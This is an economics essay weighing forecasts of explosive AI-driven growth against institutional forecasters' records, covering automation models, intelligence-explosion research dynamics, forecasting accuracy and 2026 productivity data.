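In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Workers as a group could buy about as much as without AI, so nearly all of the additional demand would have to come from owners of capital, firms building more machines, or governments that taxed the gains and gave the revenue to households.

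Firms' spending on new data centres and factories counts towards GDP just as household spending does, so weak consumption doesn't automatically mean low growth. Weak demand could cause a recession or slow the transition, and it might explain why 15 percent growth would be difficult to sustain. But it is a poor reason to expect growth of only 2 percent, because governments and central banks have considerable experience raising demand when an economy can produce more than people are buying.

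### When AI does the research

The arguments so far are about AI producing goods and services. The case for explosive growth often starts instead with AI doing research that improves AI and other technologies, which makes more research possible. Researchers have particular reason to consider this now because AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

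Sceptics reply that research has weak links too. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that tasks which are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. For example, a laboratory with unlimited hypotheses still has to run experiments. New ideas also tend to become harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

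In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues' model, the economy devotes about a third more resources to research in 2030 than it would have without AI. If that increase lasted, it would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of the gain would take decades to arrive. By 2030, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger. The researchers say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways in which better research speeds up automation and automation speeds up research.

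Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include two such feedback loops. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference lies in what the models include, not in the economists' schools of thought. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps chip designers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

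In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth approaches infinity in a finite time. Growth can't literally become infinite, so the useful result is that it keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this result with the earlier models of Aghion, Jones and their co-authors, in which weak links hold growth back. The bottleneck example shows that both can be right, because the limit on output depends on how many tasks are automated. With half of the tasks automated, output can't rise above four times its starting level. If AI then takes over three quarters and later 90 percent, the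 limit rises to 16 and then 100 times that level. Growth may therefore keep accelerating as long as AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks, but the acceleration will end if the automated share stops rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates whether recent trends are fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to quickly become able to do a larger share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks that still need people would limit progress. Each chip would also have to produce rapidly increasing amounts of research on the tasks AI can already do, because a fixed supply of computing power would have to cover more and more tasks.

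Tadepalli expresses the share of tasks and efficiency as returns, meaning how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if both returns are above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely above 1, and both have wide margins of error. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The true chance could be lower because the model leaves out possible shortages of the computing power needed to train models and run experiments. But the model also holds the number of chips fixed, while companies are adding them quickly.

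These results do not imply a 49 percent chance of explosive economic growth. Moll and Imas already accept an explosion in capabilities, and their argument is about what happens afterwards. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, the link to GDP depends on AI also automating some research outside software, and on the resulting discoveries raising output within a few years. Still, their paper seriously weakens the general claim that bottlenecks must prevent explosive growth, so a sceptic now has to argue that automation will be too slow to overcome them.

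### Which assumptions give which growth rate

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios are useful because the same equations produce ordinary growth and 15 percent growth. Only the inputs differ.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
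| Productivity on work done with AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

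Moll and Imas cite these scenarios in their favour, since even Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in the extreme one. Their own baseline of 4–5 percent is close to the substantial scenario. But the extreme scenario's inputs are less extreme than its result. It assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, which is near the top of the range that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for language models in 2023. It leaves out robots, and its 2.2-fold productivity gain is well below the roughly fivefold gain that one study estimated from conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

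The result is so large because the inputs multiply. Compared with the modest scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as much of the work on them, and the gain on each task (on a logarithmic scale) is 2.7 times as large. Together, these differences make the direct effect on productivity 20 times as large. Cheaper work also makes it profitable to build more machines, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been. If capital is much harder to expand, GDP is 21 percent above its no-AI level instead of 32 percent.

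Because the inputs are multiplied, a low value for any one of them also greatly reduces the result. By the paper's approximate formula, AI raises TFP by about 14 percent in the extreme scenario. Reducing only the share of work done with AI to its modest value of 20 percent cuts this to about 5 percent. Reducing only the number of tasks affected, or only the gain on each, cuts it to 5 or 6 percent. So Moll and Imas are right that several things have to happen quickly together, but automated research isn't one of them, because the model reaches 15 percent growth with hardly any contribution from new ideas.

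Growth at that rate would not last indefinitely. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 10 percent a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 and reaches 15.4 percent in the final 12 months, when AI is spreading fastest. The paper stops there, but its equations can be extended until AI does all cognitive work. If the gain on each task stays at its 2030 level and investment has time to catch up, the economy ends up about three and a half times as large as it would be without AI. Reaching that size would take roughly seven more years of growth at the 2030 pace. Raising output further would require better AI, robots or faster innovation.

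Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about the model's inputs: which tasks AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. The model gives growth of 2 percent without AI. When the researchers ran each person's answers through it, the median result was 5.3 percent in 2030, and a quarter of respondents' answers implied about 10 percent or more. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for growth rates directly, and the median answer was 2.4 percent for 2025–2029. The surveys differ in their dates and samples, and the higher figure depends on the model being right. But some of the gap may arise because people asked for a growth rate start from the 2 percent they are used to and don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply.

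## Past accuracy on turning points, productivity and AI progress

Forecasters have mostly failed to predict changes in growth, so economists' reasons for expecting modest growth from AI deserve less trust than they otherwise would. But large changes are rare, so forecasts of ordinary growth have usually been right.

### Recessions and booms

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12 percent. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted only five of those recessions, and the IMF predicted six. Both missed all 70 of the recessions before 2008. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a similar finding by the economist Brigden, that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more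 than a few months ahead, though it had done better with Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

An and colleagues report counts detailed enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, where the hypothesis is that a recession is coming and the evidence is that private forecasters predict growth.

| When they made the forecast | Recessions predicted, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 other years | Likelihood ratio of a growth forecast | Chance of recession after a growth forecast |
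|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 0.97 | 11.4 percent |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 0.92 | 10.9 percent |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 0.46 | 5.8 percent |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.24 | 3.0 percent |

Recessions happen in 11.7 percent of cases. Someone who knew only that, and then read a forecast of positive growth made in April of the year before, should have lowered their estimate of the chance of recession to 11.4 percent. The ratio of 0.97 is almost the same as the 0.96 in the earlier example of institutions that would rarely publish an unusual number. When forecasters did predict a recession that early, they were right in 5 of 13 cases, so a prediction of recession was much stronger evidence than the lack of one.

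Growth forecasts became informative only once the recession year had begun. By October, with the year nearly over, they were good evidence that there was no recession. If forecasts of an AI transformation work the same way, a growth forecast for 2032 will be useful evidence by the middle of 2032 but very weak evidence in 2026.

Forecasters' record on recessions is an imperfect guide to how well they would predict an AI transformation. Recessions often follow shocks that nobody could have known about a year earlier, such as a political crisis, whereas anyone can watch AI develop for years before it affects output. That should make an AI transformation easier to predict, although forecasters have never seen one.

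Why forecasters miss recessions also matters, and An and colleagues leave that question open. Forecasters may lack good data or adequate models, they may lose more from a false alarm than they gain from a correct warning, or they may be slow to absorb news. Their record on booms helps test these explanations. If the main problem were fear of wrongly predicting a recession, they should predict booms fairly well.

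Forecasters underestimate booms. An and colleagues looked at 175 years in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Forecasts for those years started at the ordinary average, and in December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. The researchers take this as some evidence that missing information matters more than bad incentives. They also mention a complaint that became common after the financial crisis, that economic models can't produce big swings away from a steady state. A forecaster who relies on such a model will predict ordinary growth whatever AI is about to do, even if they have no fear of embarrassment.

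The errors of private forecasters and the IMF were also highly correlated (above 0.9), so if one institution misses an AI transformation, the others probably will too.

### Shifts in productivity growth

A lasting change in productivity growth is a closer precedent for AI than a recession is. In a review of its own forecasting record, the CBO (2023) identifies three such changes in the US since the Second World War. Output per hour grew by 2.8 percent a year for 25 years, slowed to about 1.5 percent from 1974, sped up to more than 3 percent from 1997 and slowed again to 1.4 percent from 2006. All three shifts contributed to errors in growth forecasts. The CBO says this is because the causes of such shifts, including technological innovation, are hard to forecast and easy to identify only several years later.

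The number of years depends on the episode. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects estimates of long-run productivity growth that forecasters published at the time. The table gives some of these estimates for the 1990s speed-up, in percent a year, from the CBO, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

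| Published early in | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Edge and colleagues date the speed-up to the mid-1990s, slightly earlier than the CBO does. Whichever date is right, none of the three estimates was higher at the start of 1997 than at the start of 1995. The council still estimated 1.3 percent in 1999, then raised its estimate by 0.7 percentage points in one year.

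The 1970s slowdown took about as long to recognize. The council's estimate was 2.8 percent in 1970, 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977, and did not fall to 1.5 percent until 1979.

These forecasters had a real difficulty. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that an ordinary fluctuation is about as large as the shifts they were trying to detect. Statisticians also revised the data heavily in the late 1990s, so part of the delay came from figures that were wrong at the time. Edge and colleagues find that a simple rule reproduces the published estimates very well:

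new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

A forecaster who follows the rule attributes most of any surprise to noise. If true productivity growth jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and stays there, the forecaster will estimate 1.7 percent after one year, 2.2 percent after five and 2.6 percent after ten.

This suggests that forecasters would be very slow to recognise a moderate AI boom, such as an extra percentage point of growth a year, but much quicker to recognise explosive growth. If productivity growth jumped from 2 to 15 percent, even this rule would give an estimate of 3.5 percent after one year and 6 percent after three, and real forecasters would surely drop the rule, because no ordinary fluctuation is that large. But they would be reacting to growth that had already happened. The rule uses only past productivity, so its forecast would be the same even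 if AI laboratories were about to automate most work.

Forecasters may have followed technology carefully and concluded that past productivity was still the best guide, so the close fit doesn't prove that they ignored everything else. But the forecasts published in the 1990s show little sign that they anticipated the effects of information technology before those effects appeared in the data.

Statistical methods have improved since then. *Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP Growth* (Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, 2017) reports that its model detects shifts in long-run growth quickly and reliably using only the data available at the time. If institutions use models like this, they might recognise the next speed-up sooner than they did in 1999. But these models can detect a shift only after it begins, and the question for near-term transformative AI is whether forecasters would know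 about it beforehand.

### Why ordinary growth is usually a good forecast

Despite these misses, the CBO's growth forecasts have been fairly accurate. Its five-year forecasts of average growth from 1979 to 2018 were too high by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the typical miss in either direction was 0.8 points. The average private-sector forecast was about as accurate.

That is a good record, but a forecaster can achieve one like it without being able to foresee breaks in trend. Someone who predicted growth for every country and every year in An and colleagues' sample would have been right 88 percent of the time. Such accuracy is evidence that economies usually keep growing at their usual pace, but it is weak evidence of what the same forecaster would publish shortly before an exception.

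People who predicted exceptions have often done worse. Around 2000, economists debated whether information technology had begun a "new economy" of permanently faster productivity growth. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a research paper from Australia's central bank, notes that barely a decade later economists were debating a slowdown instead. The official and professional forecasters were slow to recognize the boom and then expected it to last too long. In early 2004, the professional forecasters' estimate of long-run productivity growth reached 2.6 percent, its highest in ten years. Productivity growth over the next ten years was only about 1.7 percent, by the CBO's averages.

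Predictions about AI itself have failed for longer. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and in 1988 Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010. All three were leading AI researchers. Machines that could do any human work by 1985 would presumably have changed economic growth, so an institution would have been right to ignore Simon and forecast ordinary growth.

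A collection of failed predictions can't show how often such predictions fail, because it leaves out the successes. These predictions were also wrong about the technology, so they don't test how very capable AI would affect growth.

Not all failed forecasts of a growth surge involve technology. *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, compares the forecasts of the White House Council of Economic Advisers with outcomes. The council projected growth of about 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. Growth was around 2.5 percent in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2 percent in 2026, which left the economy more than 2 percent smaller than the council had predicted. CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028* gives the CBO's projections as 1.4 percent for 2025 and 2.2 percent for 2026. The first was probably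 too low, but the second looks close so far, though the comparison is approximate because the CBO's figures are for calendar years. The two sets of forecasts differed mainly over tax and tariff policy, not AI.

These cases justify starting with a low probability for any predicted surge. They don't show that institutions can tell which predicted surges will happen. The CBO was right not to forecast a boom from tariffs and tax cuts, but it had also failed to forecast the boom from computers.

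### Forecasts of AI progress

Cautious forecasters have a much worse record on AI capabilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table gives some of the forecasts.

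| What they were forecasting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
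| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more aggressive than most but still much too low on both tests. The largest miss is the last one, from a December 2024 survey. Researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences predicted that the event would happen almost three decades later than it did. It happened less than two years after the survey, and Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

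It is generous to call company leaders only "slightly" too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months. That is a delay of at most a year, but if a prediction that AI will transform the economy in five years were off by the same factor of three, the transformation would take 15 years.

Todd assessed his own work and chose which forecasts to include, so this is not a controlled comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is more systematic, because the institute fixed the questions in 2022. It covers the tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the probability of 15 percent world growth. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and four of those produced large surprises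 about AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
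| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models led to all four, so it is safer to treat them as one or two surprises than as four independent ones, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So the misses on AI weren't just part of a general tendency to underestimate technology.

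Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended current trends. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or variables that move slowly. GDP growth usually moves slowly, so expecting little change is a good habit when forecasting it. The same habit will produce bad forecasts of AI capability, which changed quickly in these years.

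Accuracy on these questions does not seem to show whose views about the distant future to trust. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) by 2100 and found almost no connection. Their estimates of explosive growth are a separate question, but there is no particular reason to expect a stronger connection there.

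People who expected very capable AI soon predicted progress in 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. (Todd's much lower forecast came about half a year later and was for a year further ahead.) The group was also very close on a test of machine-learning research. Its forecasts were seven points too high on a software test, 13 points too low on a computer-use test, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

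This supports the view that short-timeline forecasters have understood the speed of AI progress better than most people. But survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Forecasters can also predict next year's test scores correctly but misinterpret what they mean.

The same group was less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. It overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem (2 percent expected, 0.6 percent actual) and underestimated the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion expected, $30.4 billion actual). Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the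 best evidence against that remark, because customers were paying almost twice as much as even these forecasters had expected.

Some forecasters have since shortened their timelines further. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development by a lot. Before the update, the author with the shortest timeline gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

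The AI Futures Project's forecasts deserve some attention because, by its own estimate, which Todd cites, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. Many readers considered that scenario wildly aggressive when it appeared. The project's new dates are still forecasts, and they rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is too high, most of the revision is unwarranted.

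All of this evidence is about what AI can do. It counts against economists who expect modest growth because they expect AI's abilities to be modest, and against the many studies that hold those abilities fixed at their 2023 or 2024 level. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, which now looks too low. But they expected even rapid progress to add little to growth, and we can only test that judgement with data on economic output.

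### Growth and productivity in 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Axios attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. The annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's growth of about 1.1 percent continued. But growth over the fiscal year that ended with that quarter was about 2.2 percent, by CRFB's slightly earlier figures, which is almost exactly what the institutions forecast.

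Building a data centre also adds to GDP even if the AI it runs turns out to be useless. The investment boom was already under way in 2025, when business investment in equipment and in intellectual property each grew by roughly 9 percent, according to the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026).

Output per hour worked is a better indicator of AI's effect on production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that productivity was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is well above the 1.4 percent average that the CBO gives for 2006 to 2022, but below the average of more than 3 percent during the computer boom. It is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so productivity growth didn't speed up during a year in which AI improved greatly.

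So far, cautious forecasters have been wrong about AI's capabilities but have not been shown wrong about its effect on productivity. The productivity record does little to favor them over their opponents, who mostly made the same prediction. Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, also expected most of the economy to continue "pretty much as normal for a while", and says most forecasters agreed.

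AI revenue could surprise everyone and still barely affect the national figures, partly because the industry is small relative to the economy. Revenue of $100 billion is about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. The value that customers get from AI could be several times larger than revenue, but even an effect of 1 percent of GDP spread over two or three years would be hard to find in productivity statistics.

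Early economic data are also uncertain. In the first quarter of 2025, according to the White House, GDP fell while gross domestic income, which should equal it, rose by 1 percent. Early estimates misled forecasters badly in the 1990s. The best decade for productivity since the early 1970s was already beginning at the start of 1997, but computers had been improving for decades without a visible effect on the productivity trend, and none of the three sets of forecasters in Edge and colleagues' table saw one yet.

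The parallel can also mislead in the other direction. In every year before 1995, the same economist would have made the same point and been right about the following year. When the computer boom came, it added one or two percentage points to growth.

How much a year without an economic takeoff should change someone's forecast depends on when they expected the takeoff to happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a takeoff by the end of 2033, spread evenly over the eight years from 2026. If 2026 ends without one, that probability falls to 37 percent. If there is still none by the end of 2029, it falls to 25 percent. Someone who thought a takeoff before 2030 was unlikely should change their forecast less after 2026, but more if growth is still ordinary in 2032.

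The 2026 figures fit the early predictions less well. Musk's prediction requires double-digit growth to begin by June 2027. The economy would have to accelerate within about six months to more than twice the pace of its best recent quarter, and productivity growth is now 2.1 percent.

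## Observations that would separate disbelief from convention

Institutions will usually forecast ordinary growth, and will usually be right, whether their forecasts reflect informed disbelief or convention. We therefore cannot use the forecasts or their accuracy to tell which reading is correct, and need observations that are more likely under one reading than the other. The most direct ones are about the forecasters. Observations of AI and the economy help less because the convention reading is compatible with any outcome, but they can still count against the informed-disbelief reading if they show that the sceptics' reasons were wrong.

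| Observation | Informed disbelief predicts | Convention predicts | Seen by December 2026 | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published probability of double-digit growth | A low figure with an argument about AI | No figure, or a band drawn from past errors | No figure | Well if one appears, weakly until then |
| Forecast changes after large AI advances | Small changes, with AI's part explained | No change until output changes | Changes of a few tenths, mostly for other reasons | Weakly so far |
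| Anonymous forecasts by staff | Close to the published ones | Higher, or with far more weight on extremes | No known survey | Very well |
| Views of the staff who know most about AI | Similar to their colleagues' | Higher than their colleagues' | Only indirect evidence | Moderately |
| Written reasons for leaving out explosive growth | Specific reasons about AI | None, or an appeal to history | Very few | Well |
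| Real interest rates | No sign of expected explosive growth | Possibly a clear sign, since investors can ignore the conventions | Little sign | Moderately |
| Wages, adoption and scientific output | Little change | Either | Little change by May 2026 | Moderately, if they change |
| AI speeding up AI research | Either, unless the disbelief is about AI itself | Either | Conflicting reports | Weakly alone |
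| Growth in 2027 | Ordinary | Either | Not yet known | Very weakly |

### How forecasts respond to AI news

If forecasters take AI progress into account, large advances should affect their numbers. The table shows how several forecasts changed over the past year or so, in percent.

| Forecast | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, world growth in 2027 | 3.2 (April 2026) | 3.4 (October 2026) | +0.2 |
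| IMF, US growth in 2026 | 2.1 (October 2025) | 2.3 (October 2026) | +0.2 |
| Federal Reserve, US growth in 2026 | 1.8 (September 2025) | 2.3 (September 2026) | +0.5 |
| CBO, US growth in 2027 and 2028 | 1.8 (September 2025) | 1.8 (February 2026) | 0 |
| IMF, Saudi growth in 2026 | 1.7 (July 2026) | −3.3 (October 2026) | −5.0 |

The Federal Reserve's figures come from American Action Forum, a US policy group, and from Securities Times' *美联储FOMC经济预期*, which also gives forecasts of 2.4 percent for 2027 and 2.2 percent for 2028. Forecasts for 2026 are a poor test because much of the year's output had already been produced by September.

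The table includes the Saudi row for comparison. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF cut Saudi Arabia's growth forecast by five points in three months because of the war in the Middle East, and that it expects Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by double digits this year. So the IMF does publish extreme forecasts. But the war had already disrupted oil shipments, and economists know how to estimate lost output from lost exports. IMF staff could estimate that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth by 0.9 points without other supplies, and by about 0.3 points with them. They have no equally familiar method for estimating the effect of an AI system that can do a research job.

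AI has affected the IMF's forecasts through spending. In January 2026 the IMF raised its forecast for US growth that year by 0.3 points, partly because of investment in data centres, chips and power supply, according to Kaohoon International's *IMF Raises 2026 Global Growth Outlook amid Shifting Tariffs*. That month's *World Economic Outlook Update* (IMF, 2026) describes technology investment as offsetting the damage from trade policy. By July, demand for AI was helping the countries that supply the hardware, according to the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (IMF, 2026). The IMF responded fairly quickly, but it was responding to orders and construction already in the data. A forecaster who had changed their mind about what AI can do would mainly revise later years.

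The CBO has gone further by including an effect of AI on productivity in its February 2026 baseline. It was the first CBO baseline to do so explicitly, according to Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The effect is 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to both AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* and the reporters Lawder and Cowan. This adds only about 1 percent to output over a decade. Other factors, such as slow growth of the labour supply, offset it, so the CBO left its growth forecasts for the years after 2026 generally unchanged from January 2025.

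CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy's potential growth will slow from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–2030 to 1.8 percent in 2031–2036, and attributes the slowdown to weaker growth in output per worker. CBO therefore expects productivity growth to slow in the same years when short-timeline forecasters expect it to rise sharply.

That makes the CBO forecast the best case for informed disbelief among the main forecasts, since the CBO's staff considered AI and estimated its effect. It is unclear how they arrived at 0.1 points. The figure is close to the estimates from Acemoglu's method, and if it comes from similar inputs, it also assumes AI that hardly improves. Huxiu reports that each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes US deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, one extra point of growth would be worth around $3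 trillion, which Congress might spend before it arrived. This gives a budget office another reason for caution, so staff who privately expected a boom might still hesitate to put it in the baseline.

None of these forecasts can show how institutions responded to the AI advances of autumn 2026. The CBO's baseline uses economic data as of 3 December 2025. Federal Reserve officials made their latest projections on 15 and 16 September, shortly after AI solved its first famous open problem in mathematics. The IMF's directors discussed the October outlook on 28 September, and its exchange-rate assumptions stop in August. Federal Reserve officials discussed "fast-moving changes in technology" at their October meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), but they don't publish growth projections then. Their December projections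 will allow the first comparison, followed by the IMF's and the CBO's early in 2027.

Even then, the size of the change will be hard to interpret, because a forecaster who sincerely doubts that AI will raise growth much and an official who ignored the news might publish almost the same number. If a typical economist in Karger and colleagues' survey raised their probability of rapid AI progress from 14 to 50 percent, their growth forecast would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the Federal Reserve's ordinary revision for 2026.

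A forecaster's explanation will be more useful than its number. If the CBO keeps its 0.1 points and explains why much better AI would still add so little, that supports informed disbelief, whereas keeping the figure because its inputs are still based on the AI of 2024 supports convention. Changes to forecasts for 2030 and later are also better evidence than changes to forecasts for 2027, which depend heavily on how many data centres companies build.

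### Probabilities and reasons

An institution that had considered explosive growth and thought it very unlikely could publish a probability for it, but none of the main forecasters does. The closest is the CBO's estimate of a two-thirds chance that nominal growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year through 2036. With inflation of about 2 percent, the top of that range is real growth of roughly 3 percent.

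A jump to 15 percent growth in 2032 would raise the decade's average far above the range. If the third of the probability outside the range is split evenly above and below it, the CBO gives all such outcomes at most a one in six chance. That estimate would be evidence against short timelines if it came from an assessment of AI. If the range is instead based on the size of past errors, as similar ranges elsewhere are, the estimate would be the same whatever staff thought about AI.

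The lack of a published probability is only weak evidence for convention, because a forecaster who thinks explosive growth absurd also has little reason to publish one, just as the IMF publishes none for an asteroid strike. But this explanation is weaker than it was two years ago, because the institutions have now held workshops and drawn up scenarios on AI. The scenario the IMF lists by name in its October outlook is about commodity and bond markets.

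Written reasons would separate disbelief from convention nearly as well as probabilities would, provided that the reasons depend on AI and not just on the history of growth. For example, if an economist wrote that "hospitals will need ten years to approve these systems," others could check the claim, and the economist would have to withdraw it if hospitals approved them in two. Wynne and Derr's article for the Dallas Fed is still unusual in giving any reason for discounting explosive growth.

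### What staff think privately

The best single test would be an anonymous survey of the people who make the forecasts. It should ask for their mean forecast and their probability of double-digit growth by 2035, since their median could look ordinary whether or not they take explosive growth seriously. If their answers matched the published numbers, publishing rules could not explain why the forecasts leave out explosive growth. If many of them gave double-digit growth a 10 or 20 percent chance, the published forecasts would be leaving out much of what they believe.

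Matching answers could still reflect convention, though. Some staff may have spent their careers extending past trends without ever thinking about AI, and they would give the same 2 percent in private. The survey would also have to ask for their reasons or test whether they knew what recent AI systems can do.

There appears to be no published survey of this kind, and papers that staff publish under their own names are only a partial substitute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board find that AI has so far had small effects on productivity. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June. They also say AI has the features of a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity for many years. Both views are compatible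 with almost any forecast for 2032.

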